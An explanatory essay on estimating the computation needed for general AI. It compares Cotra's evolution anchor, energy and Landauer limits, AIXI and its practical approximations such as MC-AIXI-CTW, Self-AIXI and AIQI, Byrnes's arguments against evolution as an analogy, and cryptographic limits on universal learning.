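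In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check Cotra's figure with a different method. They converted the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun to FLOP, using the FLOP per joule of a human brain or of a whole human body. This gives upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively, both slightly below Cotra's.

The agreement is weak support. About 3 × 10^33 joules of sunlight have reached the Earth over the past 600 million years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and at that rate the sunlight would power around 10^47 FLOP. The much lower limits must include only a tiny share of that sunlight, so they depend almost entirely on the size of that share.

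### A cautious upper limit

Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP assumes that human-designed methods need almost as much computation as simulating natural selection, starting from a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. She doubts this. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP, which the nematodes in her estimate would perform in a hundredth of a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

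She also sees ways to improve on natural selection directly. The size of a wild population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, and is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs. An animal's survival also depends partly on chance, while a developer could test the desired abilities more cleanly.

Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and says that 75% is also defensible. So 10^41 FLOP is an upper limit in a looser sense than a mathematical bound. It is also the middle of a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude.

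The figure also leaves out whatever evolution achieved before there were neurons, and the possibility that simulating the DNA of very simple animals would take more computation than simulating their nerves. Cotra mentions both, and chose not to lower her estimate to account for expected savings, partly to make up for these omissions. The figure also excludes simulating the world the animals lived in, which is the subject of an online discussion, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*.

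### The price in energy

In 2022, Epoch AI compared the evolution anchor with PaLM, a large language model that Google had trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and put the gap at 17 orders of magnitude. For Grok 4's training run, the gap is a little over 14 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 200 trillion. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would close that gap in about 20 years. But after about seven years, at the efficiency of today's chips, a single run would use as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

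At 6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the peak efficiency of the largest data centre, 10^41 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^29 joules. That is as much electricity as the world uses in 1.7 billion years, nearly three times as long as animals have had neurons. At five US cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost around 2 × 10^21 dollars, or about 20 million years of world economic output.

Animals did this computation on little power. If worms' neurons are as efficient as human ones, 10^25 FLOP/s takes about 200 gigawatts, roughly a seventeenth of the world's current electricity generation. On Cotra's figures, brains are about 80 times as efficient as the chips, but the main difference is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

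Better chips would reduce the price, up to a point. Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature

If each FLOP erased only one bit, 10^41 FLOP would take 3 × 10^20 joules, or about three years of the world's electricity. An ordinary chip erases many bits per FLOP. If it erased a thousand, the computation would take about 3,000 years of the world's electricity. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could go below the limit, but nobody has built one that could do a computation this large.

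### A fixed cost and one that doubles with every bit

No comparable total exists for AIXItl, because its cost doubles with every bit added to the length limit l and nobody knows how long the shortest adequate program is. With 10^41 FLOP and one operation per program, AIXItl could try all programs of up to 136 bits, or 17 bytes, for a single decision. The table shows how better chips affect both costs.

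| Efficiency of the chips | Years of world electricity for 10^41 FLOP | Longest program AIXItl could try in one cycle with one year's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.7 billion | 105 bits |
| A thousand times better | 1.7 million | 115 bits |
| A million times better | 1,700 | 125 bits |
| Landauer's limit, one bit erased per FLOP | 3 | 134 bits |

An improvement that shortens the evolutionary run from 1.7 billion years to three years increases the maximum length of the programs AIXItl can search by less than four bytes.

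Evolution also had a huge space to search. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, far too few for evolution to have found the human genome by trying genomes at random.

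Moravec explains how a search can avoid testing every combination of parts. Suppose a device has 100 parts, each of which can be one of two kinds. Testing every combination takes 2^100 trials, or about 10^30. If the designer can perfect ten parts at a time, the search takes only ten rounds of 2^10 trials, or 10,240 in all, plus some work to fit the pieces together. The resulting device will probably be less efficient than the best possible one.

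The shortcut works only if each piece is useful before the rest exists, so that selection can favor good versions over bad ones. This is true of animals at least some of the time, because a slightly better eye or memory already helps them. AIXItl tests each program separately and never uses a fairly good one as the starting point for a better one.

AIXItl offers more generality in return. Its theorem covers every program within the length and time limits that can justify its own estimates, including any that are far more capable than people. The evolutionary figure is based on one result on one planet. If that result took exceptional luck, a second run of the same size might not produce anything intelligent.

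## The case that efficiency is the problem to be solved

AIXItl and simulated evolution would both reach intelligence by working through far more candidates than anyone has the computing power to try. People who hold the third view think such methods leave out what needs explaining, which is how to reach intelligence efficiently.

A lock with twelve dials of ten digits each has 10^12 combinations. Someone who knows nothing about locks can open it by trying them all, but at three seconds each this could take 95,000 years. A locksmith who knows how to feel when a single dial is in the right position needs at most 120 tries, or six minutes.

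Exhaustive search can reach almost any goal, as long as a program can recognise success. It would eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, or a working design for any machine that can be built. Success with unlimited computation is therefore poor evidence of intelligence. A good mathematician stands out because she finds the proof after considering a few dozen ideas. On this view, AIXI combines a precise definition of success with an exhaustive search, and nearly all the work of building an AGI remains.

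But Hutter's example of driving shows that the condition about recognising success matters. Exhaustive search can't supply an exact definition of the goal, even though that definition may be a small part of the work.

### Complexity and understanding

In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?*, Hector Levesque (2009) imagines a person who can't add but has a book for finding the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every case would need 10^200 entries, too many to print. A one-page book could explain how to add in columns, but a person following it would be adding. So nobody could get the answers right from a book small enough to print without following some procedure for addition.

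Aaronson makes a related point about knowledge. When he wrote in 2011, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. He asks why we know this number but not "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1", since each description picks out exactly one number. He answers that we have a fast method for turning the first description into digits, but nobody has proved that any method is fast for the second. Similarly, AIXI's action rule specifies the best action but comes with no fast method for finding it, so an agent that had only the rule would not know what to do.

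People who deny that a lookup table of conversations understands English can point to its size instead of relying on intuition. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person can keep talking with the same brain. Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental keeps computers from thinking, it has to do with efficiency.

His argument works better for denying understanding than for attributing it. A pocket calculator adds quickly using very little memory, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers.

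### Definitions that include scarcity

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. He means that the system's processor and memory are finite, that tasks can arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and that new tasks and evidence may have any content. An emergency doctor works under all these conditions. She can't run every test, patients can arrive at any time and need treatment quickly, and one of them may have a disease she has never seen.

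AIXI meets only the condition about content. AIXItl is finite, but it would be too slow to meet any deadline. This problem does not arise in Hutter's framework because the environment does not change until AIXItl has finished its 2^l · t steps of calculation.

A supporter of Legg and Hutter's measure can reply that a slow system can still be highly intelligent, and that speed should be measured separately. The facts don't settle which usage of "intelligence" is correct. Wang's definition gives engineers conditions to design for, but no score for comparing two systems that both meet them.

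François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, does offer a score. He argues that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or practice. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Without the weights that he gives to different tasks, his measure is roughly:

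intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. Suppose two programs each start with built-in knowledge worth 50 games and reach the same skill at a new game, one after 10,000 games and the other after 100. The second scores 67 times as high on this task (10,050 ÷ 150).

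Chollet's formula doesn't include computation, although he mentions that one could also count computing time or energy. AIXI starts with very little built-in knowledge and learns from about as little experience as possible, so it might do extremely well on his measure. His argument therefore counts against systems that need enormous amounts of practice but has little force against AIXI, whereas Wang's definition excludes AIXI.

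### Engineers in place of evolution

None of these definitions explains how anyone would find an efficient learner. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes up that question in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He argues that people will not find one the way evolution did, and he describes the scenario he rejects by three conditions:

1. An outer loop searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
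2. The outer loop does most of the design work, and the programmers don't know how the result works.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so it needs no help from the outer loop to answer a question.

Human evolution meets all three conditions. Natural selection produced the brain from nothing, and a person can use that brain to answer hard questions without further evolution.

Byrnes expects AGI to meet at most two. Engineers might write the learning algorithm themselves and let a search adjust a few settings, such as the number of layers in a network. That would break the second condition. Or the system might have to keep changing its own parameters in order to think through a new problem, which would break the third. He considers this likely because people also learn while they think. He prefers a different comparison:

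| In a person | In an AI system that plays Pac-Man |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running the system |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers do the work that evolution did. If the comparison is right, the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP can't be used to estimate how much compute developers will use. They would pay for the training in the second row and for the research needed to write the source code.

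Byrnes also gives a rule for when automated search is worthwhile. The algorithm being searched for should take little computation to run, so that the search can test it millions of times, and it should be too complicated for people to design by hand. An image classifier meets both requirements. At a thousand images a second, a search can run it a billion times in under twelve days, and nobody could write down everything that distinguishes a truck from a bus.

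A learning algorithm fits neither, in his view. A single run can take weeks on a large cluster, and the principles are simple, such as that something seen before is likely to turn up again. AlphaStar's learning algorithm had many components, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some settings. (Computers have discovered learning rules as well, though within frameworks that people wrote.)

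Even a successful search might produce a slow program. If the inner algorithm needs to store and retrieve numbers, a search over neural networks may find a network that imitates a memory by multiplying matrices. A programmer who knew what the algorithm needed would use the chip's memory directly. Byrnes expects the imitation to be several orders of magnitude slower, but he has no measurement for an AGI. He also admits that this slowdown doesn't apply to any part of the algorithm that is well suited to matrix multiplication.

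He also distinguishes the possible from the practical in his other writing. He says no law of physics prevents a machine from acquiring common sense in a millisecond, but he plans for it to take weeks or months. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he grants that a language model could do anything in a trivial sense, by writing out the steps of a Turing machine that it doesn't understand. He dismisses this as unrealistic and expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he likewise says that only the pursuit of goals and the imitation of people explain impressive feats "in practice".

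A proof that an algorithm is possible doesn't show that it is impractical. An impractical algorithm must need too much computation, and Byrnes doesn't estimate how much these algorithms would need. He does give most of the numbers needed to make that estimate for a search over learners.

### The cost of searching for a learner

At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years (about 10^9 seconds). In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes reports that this much computation cost around ten million dollars in 2019. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equals 500 such lifetimes of computation, and the evolution anchor equals 10^17.

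Suppose an outer loop tests 500 candidate learners by letting each learn for a lifetime. If one random candidate in a million worked, the chance of finding one that worked would be about 1 in 2,000, and the failures would provide almost no information about where to look next. Nobody knows the proportion, but a random program is far more likely to crash or do nothing than to learn.

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP is uncertain. Cotra multiplied it by about a thousand in her central case, partly because present-day models need much more data than a person does. Byrnes thinks it should be lowered instead. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough to match the brain. He would then reduce that figure by roughly another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it without simulating neurons.

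He offers no calculation for the factor of 100 but illustrates it with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate it exactly, which is 120 times the clock speed of the 25-megahertz computers that had run rougher imitations well in the 1990s.

The last column below shows how many yes-or-no design choices a developer could test in every combination.

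| Assumption about one lifetime | FLOP per lifetime | Lifetimes for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's thousandfold correction | 10^27 | half of one | none |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, no correction | 10^24 | 500 | 8 |
| Byrnes's 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^23 | 5,000 | 12 |
| The same, with his further factor of 100 | 10^21 | 500,000 | 18 |

Even the most favourable row allows only 18 choices. That would be enough to tune an existing learner but not to write one from scratch, since a compact program for training a small language model might take 80,000 bits.

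A search that builds on its successes would do better, but it has to wait for each generation's results before starting the next. AlphaStar's training took 14 days and 10^23 FLOP, so Byrnes estimates that 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days at the same speed. Fifty generations of ten learners each would use the 500 lifetimes and take about 19 years. More chips would shorten this only if a learner could do many things at once, and later learning may depend on earlier learning, as it does for a student.

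Byrnes doubts that programmers would work this way. He expects them to look at each result, work out what went wrong and test a fix in a small experiment, as engineers ordinarily do. He thinks one or two full-length runs might then be enough. As far as he knows, OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, at full size only once, after using smaller runs to choose the settings.

Automated searches can use small experiments too. The limit of 500 applies to a search that runs every candidate for a whole lifetime. A search that could identify promising learners after an hour could test far more candidates.

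### The bitter lesson

Hand design has a poor record in AI. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that take advantage of growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while many researchers had hoped to win by capturing how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and other features, but neural networks later learned better ones from data.

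Search produced better edge detectors than engineers designed by hand. If the same holds for learning algorithms, search may also produce better ones than engineers can write. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed AI-generating algorithms largely for this reason.

Sutton's examples are consistent with Byrnes's rule. People wrote Deep Blue's search procedure and the training procedures for the vision networks. The computers examined the positions or found the features, which were numerous and quick to test. But the rule depends on how long testing takes. A learner that takes a month to test today may take a minute on future hardware, and its simplicity would then be the only reason to design it by hand.

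Sutton's lesson gives little reason to hope that AIXItl can be run. Deep Blue skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice and searched the rest to a limited depth, because following every line to its end would have taken far more computation than the universe can supply. The methods that won in Sutton's examples improved substantially with each new generation of hardware, whereas doubling the hardware only lets AIXItl consider programs one bit longer.

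### Knowing that an efficient learner exists

The human brain proves that an efficient learner is possible, since it runs on 20 watts and becomes competent within a couple of decades. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. He guesses that once people understand this algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch.

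But nobody understands it yet. Byrnes says there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. One objection is that if a much better learning algorithm existed, someone would have found it after decades of work and billions of dollars. He replies that good ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. Wheeled suitcases came surprisingly late, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He concedes that such cases are rare among technologies that promise large profits.

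These examples weaken the objection, but they also make it harder to say when the discovery will come. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years and adds that nobody really knows. Kalai's suggestion about conversation programs also applies here, since an efficient program can exist and still be extremely hard to find. If researchers design the program by hand instead of using simulated evolution, the search takes their thought rather than computation, and no one has a unit for measuring how much thought remains.

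Whether the brain's learning algorithm could be designed by hand or found by search depends on how complicated it is. Byrnes argues that it must be simple enough to fit in the genome, but that is a loose limit, since even one per cent of the genome's 750 megabytes is 7.5 megabytes, or 750 times the length of the 80,000-bit program. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes a rival view, on which evolution filled the brain with finely adjusted machinery, much as if it had trained on millions of lifetimes. In that case the learner would be too complicated to design by hand and would take too much computation to find by search, so Byrnes's rule would support neither method.

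He rejects this view for two main reasons. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that their ancestors used on the savannah, so whatever makes this possible must be general. And little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so the decisive change can't have been very large. But a general algorithm can have many parts, and a short last step doesn't show that the machinery people share with chimpanzees is simple. That machinery took nearly all of the 600 million years to evolve.

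## Can AIXI be scaled down without losing its generality?

By 2008, researchers had tried several times to turn AIXI into a practical method. Legg called the results "a mere shadow of their original founding theory" and asked whether researchers had not yet found the right way to convert the theory or had reached a fundamental limit. The next year, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) presented an agent that could run on an ordinary workstation.

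The MC-AIXI-CTW agent keeps the form of AIXI's action rule but replaces the two parts that are infeasible to compute. It uses context tree weighting instead of the sum over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search instead of the enumeration of all futures.

### Averaging over trees instead of programs

Context tree weighting predicts a string of bits, one bit at a time. Its models are trees that branch on the most recent bits. The simplest tree has no branches and treats every position in the string alike. A larger one branches on whether the last bit was 0 or 1 and makes a separate prediction for each case. Either branch may split again on the bit before that, and so on down to a fixed depth D.

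Each branch ends in a pair of counts. If a zeros and b ones have followed that context so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

(b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1)

This gives ½ before any data and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

With D = 1 there are only two trees, and each starts with half the weight. Suppose the string begins with 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree ignores the previous bit. It counts three ones and three zeros after the initial 0, and assigns those six bits a probability of 5/1024. The second tree keeps separate counts for the bits that follow a 0, which are all ones, and the bits that follow a 1, which are all zeros. It assigns the same six bits a probability of 5/16 × 5/16, or 25/256. This is 20 times as high, so the second tree now has 20/21 of the weight. For the next bit, the first tree gives a 1 a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.875,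 so the weighted average is 6/7.

With D = 2 there are five trees. One has no splits. The other four split on the last bit, and each of the two resulting branches either stops or splits once more. Let p and q be the probabilities that the two versions of the left branch assign to their share of the data, and let r and s be the same for the right branch. The four trees then assign the data probabilities pr, ps, qr and qs, which add up to (p + q) × (r + s). The algorithm can therefore add up each branch separately and multiply once, without evaluating the four trees one by one.

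The same shortcut works at every branching point of a deeper tree:

P(point) = ½ × (probability from the point's own counts) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch)

At the top of the tree, this formula gives the exact average over all the trees. A new bit changes only the points on the path that matches the most recent bits. Each extra level roughly squares the number of trees, which grows from 2 to 5, 26, 677 and then 458,330. At D = 32 that number has about 760 million digits, but the algorithm updates only 33 points for each bit.

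The halves in the formula act as a prior. A tree that takes n bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^(−n), as a program does in the Solomonoff prior. To use the method in an agent, Veness and colleagues write actions and percepts as one long string. The agent predicts the bits of its percepts and uses its actions only as context.

### Sampling futures

One of the test tasks is a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent plans 12 moves ahead. It has four possible moves and can receive two different percepts after each, so a full enumeration would cover 8^12 futures, or about 69 billion. The agent simulates 500 of them:

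1. Start from the present and pick an action, favouring those that have done well or that few simulations have tried.
2. Draw a percept at random from the context trees' predictions.
3. Repeat both steps until the simulation reaches a situation that no earlier one has reached.
4. From there, act at random up to the planning horizon.
5. Use the total reward to update the average of every action along the way.

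The score in the first step is the action's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus:

C × √(ln(visits to the situation) ÷ visits to the action)

With C = 1, suppose the agent has simulated one action 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the agent simulates the second action next. If the simulations continued forever, the averages would converge on the values full enumeration would give. The agent can stop at any time and take the action that looks best so far.

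### Results on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. The table shows what it needed to reach optimal or nearly optimal play on eight of the tasks, using a workstation with eight processor cores.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
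| Maze with cheese | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are easy to check. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper against the repeat. This comes out one point ahead every four rounds on average, which is the 0.25 that the agent scored. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with a king, a queen and a jack. Against an opponent who makes no exploitable mistakes, the second player can win at most 1/18 of a point a round, or 0.056, and the agent's score rounds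 to 0.06. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so not even a player who won every game could average more than 0.67. (The opponent moved at random.)

The agent did at least as well as two rival general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all the tasks where they could be compared. U-Tree became so slow that 50,000 steps of training could take two days. Active-LZ had to list every possible percept at each step, which took too long in tic-tac-toe.

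Most of the tasks needed little planning. Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner, which compares only the first action and assumes random moves afterwards, and it scored almost as well on nearly everything. The clear exception was the extended tiger task, in which the agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. It can listen for the tiger only while sitting, losing one point each time, and has to stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner averaged −0.97, about the same as listening forever, while the tree search averaged 3.97.

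The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent sees only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it, and it can smell whether food is nearby. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to say how far from optimal the agent's play was.

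### What the agent gave up

In Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits to record and the context trees use only the last 96 bits, so events more than four moves ago can't affect the agent's predictions. AIXI would consider every computable pattern in its whole history. Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's prediction errors shrink towards zero in worlds whose rules never change and depend only on the last few steps. They say it would do poorly in other worlds, and that expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic.

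Looking further back would add little computation, which grows only in proportion to D, but the agent would need too much experience to learn some rules. For example, a game might show 40 lights, each on or off at random, and reward the agent for saying whether the number of lit ones is odd. A very short program describes this rule, so AIXI would give it a high weight and learn it quickly. But switching any single light changes the answer, so a context tree needs separate counts for all 2^40 patterns. At one round a second, that many rounds would take about 35,000 years. With context tree weighting, the experience needed to learn this kind of rule grows exponentially with the number of lights.

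The scaled-down agent needed a lot of practice even on simple tasks. It played five million rounds of Kuhn poker, which would take a person 40 years at one round a minute, 40 hours a week. It has lost much of AIXI's ability to learn from little experience.

The agent also loses AIXI's ability to decide when to explore. That would require planning much further ahead than it can feasibly compute, so Veness and colleagues make it act at random, often at first and less often later. In Pac-Man, the share of random moves falls to half after about 69,000 moves.

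"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests replacing the last D bits with the answers to any D yes-or-no questions about the history, which would take no more computation apart from the time needed to answer them. If one of the questions were "Is the number of lit lights odd?", the agent would learn the game within a few rounds, but somebody has to think of the right questions first.

### Later agents

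In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), an outside source, such as a human expert, supplies new knowledge while the agent is running, and the agent uses it to build new models of its environment. The paper proves that the value of this agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, converges to that of the best available sequence of models. In simulations, including one of controlling an epidemic, the agent quickly made use of new knowledge. It is a working program, but some of its generality comes from whoever supplies the knowledge.

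Most other work in this line is theoretical. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter observed in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that theorists had proved many optimality results for AIXI and related agents, but that experiments were lacking.

AIXI plans from scratch at every step and discards the work afterwards. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues propose an alternative in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as it predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. This action is often slightly better than what it would usually do, so it learns to predict the improved behaviour and then improves on that in turn.

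The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. Self-AIXI is still impractical to run, as Catt and colleagues acknowledge. It averages over all computable environments, as AIXI does, and also over policies. They also ran a small experiment with context trees, in which the self-predicting agent beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two.

The theorem assumes that the agent's own behaviour meets a technical condition, which Catt and colleagues expect to hold except in exotic cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also reports a proof that Self-AIXI matches AIXI in the long run, under certain conditions. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee consider the assumptions in the original proof unjustified. They show that Self-AIXI does not need them if it occasionally acts at random, though its performance is then only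 close to the best possible.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Many practical learning systems are model-free in this sense, but nobody had proved that such an agent could do well in general environments. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, assuming that the correct prediction is among those it considers. Its future rewards depend on its own later choices, so it must be able to predict itself. The known way to guarantee that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device.

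The theorem does not specify how long "eventually" is. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, and the margin is a tenth of the maximum. AIQI must then act at random no more than once in 10,000 steps. The proof covers sequences of about 390 actions, including some that the agent would produce only through a long run of random choices, so it guarantees good performance only once the prediction error has fallen below roughly 10^-1,680. AIQI might do well much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

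AIQI is also less general than AIXI when it learns from someone else's actions. If it watched a clumsy cook ruin several soufflés, it would learn that starting a soufflé leads to a bad result, even if it could have made a good one itself. Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI with context trees and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. These tasks are too small to show whether either method would work on harder ones.

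### A limit from cryptography

A richer predictor could recover some of the lost generality, but probably not all of it. Hutter doubts that anyone could remove the factor 2^l from AIXItl without giving up universality, and cryptography gives a strong reason to agree.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short secret key into a long string of bits that look like coin flips. Cryptographers assume that some generators are secure, meaning that no efficient program without the key can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, however many earlier bits it has had time to read.

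Suppose the generator's code takes 1,000 bits and its key another 256. A program of 1,256 bits can then output the string, so the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor would stay below about 900 plus a constant, however long the string. An efficient learner can do no better than give each bit a probability of one half, which means a squared error of a quarter per bit, or 250,000 after a million bits. It could not try every key, because there are about 10^77 of them, far more than today's chips could test with a year of the world's electricity.

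So if secure generators exist, no efficient learner can predict every source that is itself efficient to run. In 1989, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved a similar limit for much simpler rules. Their learner sees examples labelled yes or no and has to predict new labels slightly better than chance. If problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, no efficient learner can do this for every small logical formula, or for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, like a turnstile. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but an efficient universal learner would break much of the encryption in use today.

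A defender of scaled-down agents can reply that in most of nature, unlike in a cipher, a partly correct model can still predict well. Cryptographers design generators so that a key with 255 of its 256 bits right predicts no better than a random one. But Newton's theory of gravity is slightly wrong and still predicts eclipses very well, and a child who knows half the grammar of a language can already understand a lot. People are generally intelligent even though they can't predict the output of a good generator either. A learner could therefore be general enough for the real world without being universal.

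This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the limit rules out AGI. However, it means giving up AIXI's main attraction, that its designer never had to decide what kinds of patterns the world contains. A practical agent needs a narrower class of models, and no theorem establishes which class both covers the real world and is quick to learn.

The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW also fail to learn many patterns that cryptography doesn't make hard. The game with 40 lights involves no cipher, and a program that counted the lights would solve it almost at once. One attempt to learn more of these patterns is to train neural networks on the output of random programs.

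### What a practical version would have to do

A convincing demonstration would use one agent, with the same settings throughout, on many tasks that its designers had not seen when they chose its class of models. Veness and colleagues adjusted their agent for each task, with context depths from 32 to 96 bits and planning horizons from 2 to 12 steps. The agent in a convincing demonstration should also match the best learners not based on AIXI, given the same computation and experience. If it couldn't, AIXI might still describe what a good learner does, but developers would have no reason to start from it.

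The most informative measurement would be how much more experience the agent needs as tasks become harder. In a game like the one with lights, an agent that uses context trees needs to see about a million patterns if 20 lights matter and a trillion if 40 do, so doubling the number of lights squares the experience it needs. If a new agent needed only two or four times as much experience when the number of lights doubled, more data and faster computers might allow it to progress from Kuhn poker to driving a car.

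## Can an evolutionary search be made cheap enough?

The estimate that repeating evolution would take 10^41 FLOP assumes that simulating only neurons is enough and that the first attempt works. If either assumption is wrong, the figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. It could also be much lower, because a developer would not have to copy everything natural selection did.

### The world around the neurons

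In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Nuño Sempere points out that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation of evolution also has to compute the world that produces those stimuli. A program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Sempere mentions the video game Minecraft, which takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, as an example of a world that needs little compute. The table compares it with worlds that need more, using Cotra's figures of 10^21 worms and 10^16 seconds.

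| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The worms' neurons | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| One copy of Minecraft for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| One copy of Minecraft for every worm | 5 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom in the worms' bodies | 10^53 | 10^69 |

The world in the second row would only double Cotra's estimate, but about 50 million worms would have to share each copy of the game. The last row is based on the assumptions that a worm weighs a millionth of a gram and contains about 10^17 atoms, and that each atom takes one operation per simulated femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), a typical time step in simulations of molecules.

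Shulman and Bostrom agree that simulating the physical world with full accuracy would be out of reach, but they doubt it would be necessary. AI programs already learn in very simple worlds, such as games and systems for proving theorems, and a world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Cotra likewise noted that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated one, but they would have to evolve in real time, which might take millions of years.

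Sempere does not estimate the missing computation. He suggests that readers change their beliefs about when AGI will arrive by 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much they had relied on the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but made little progress.

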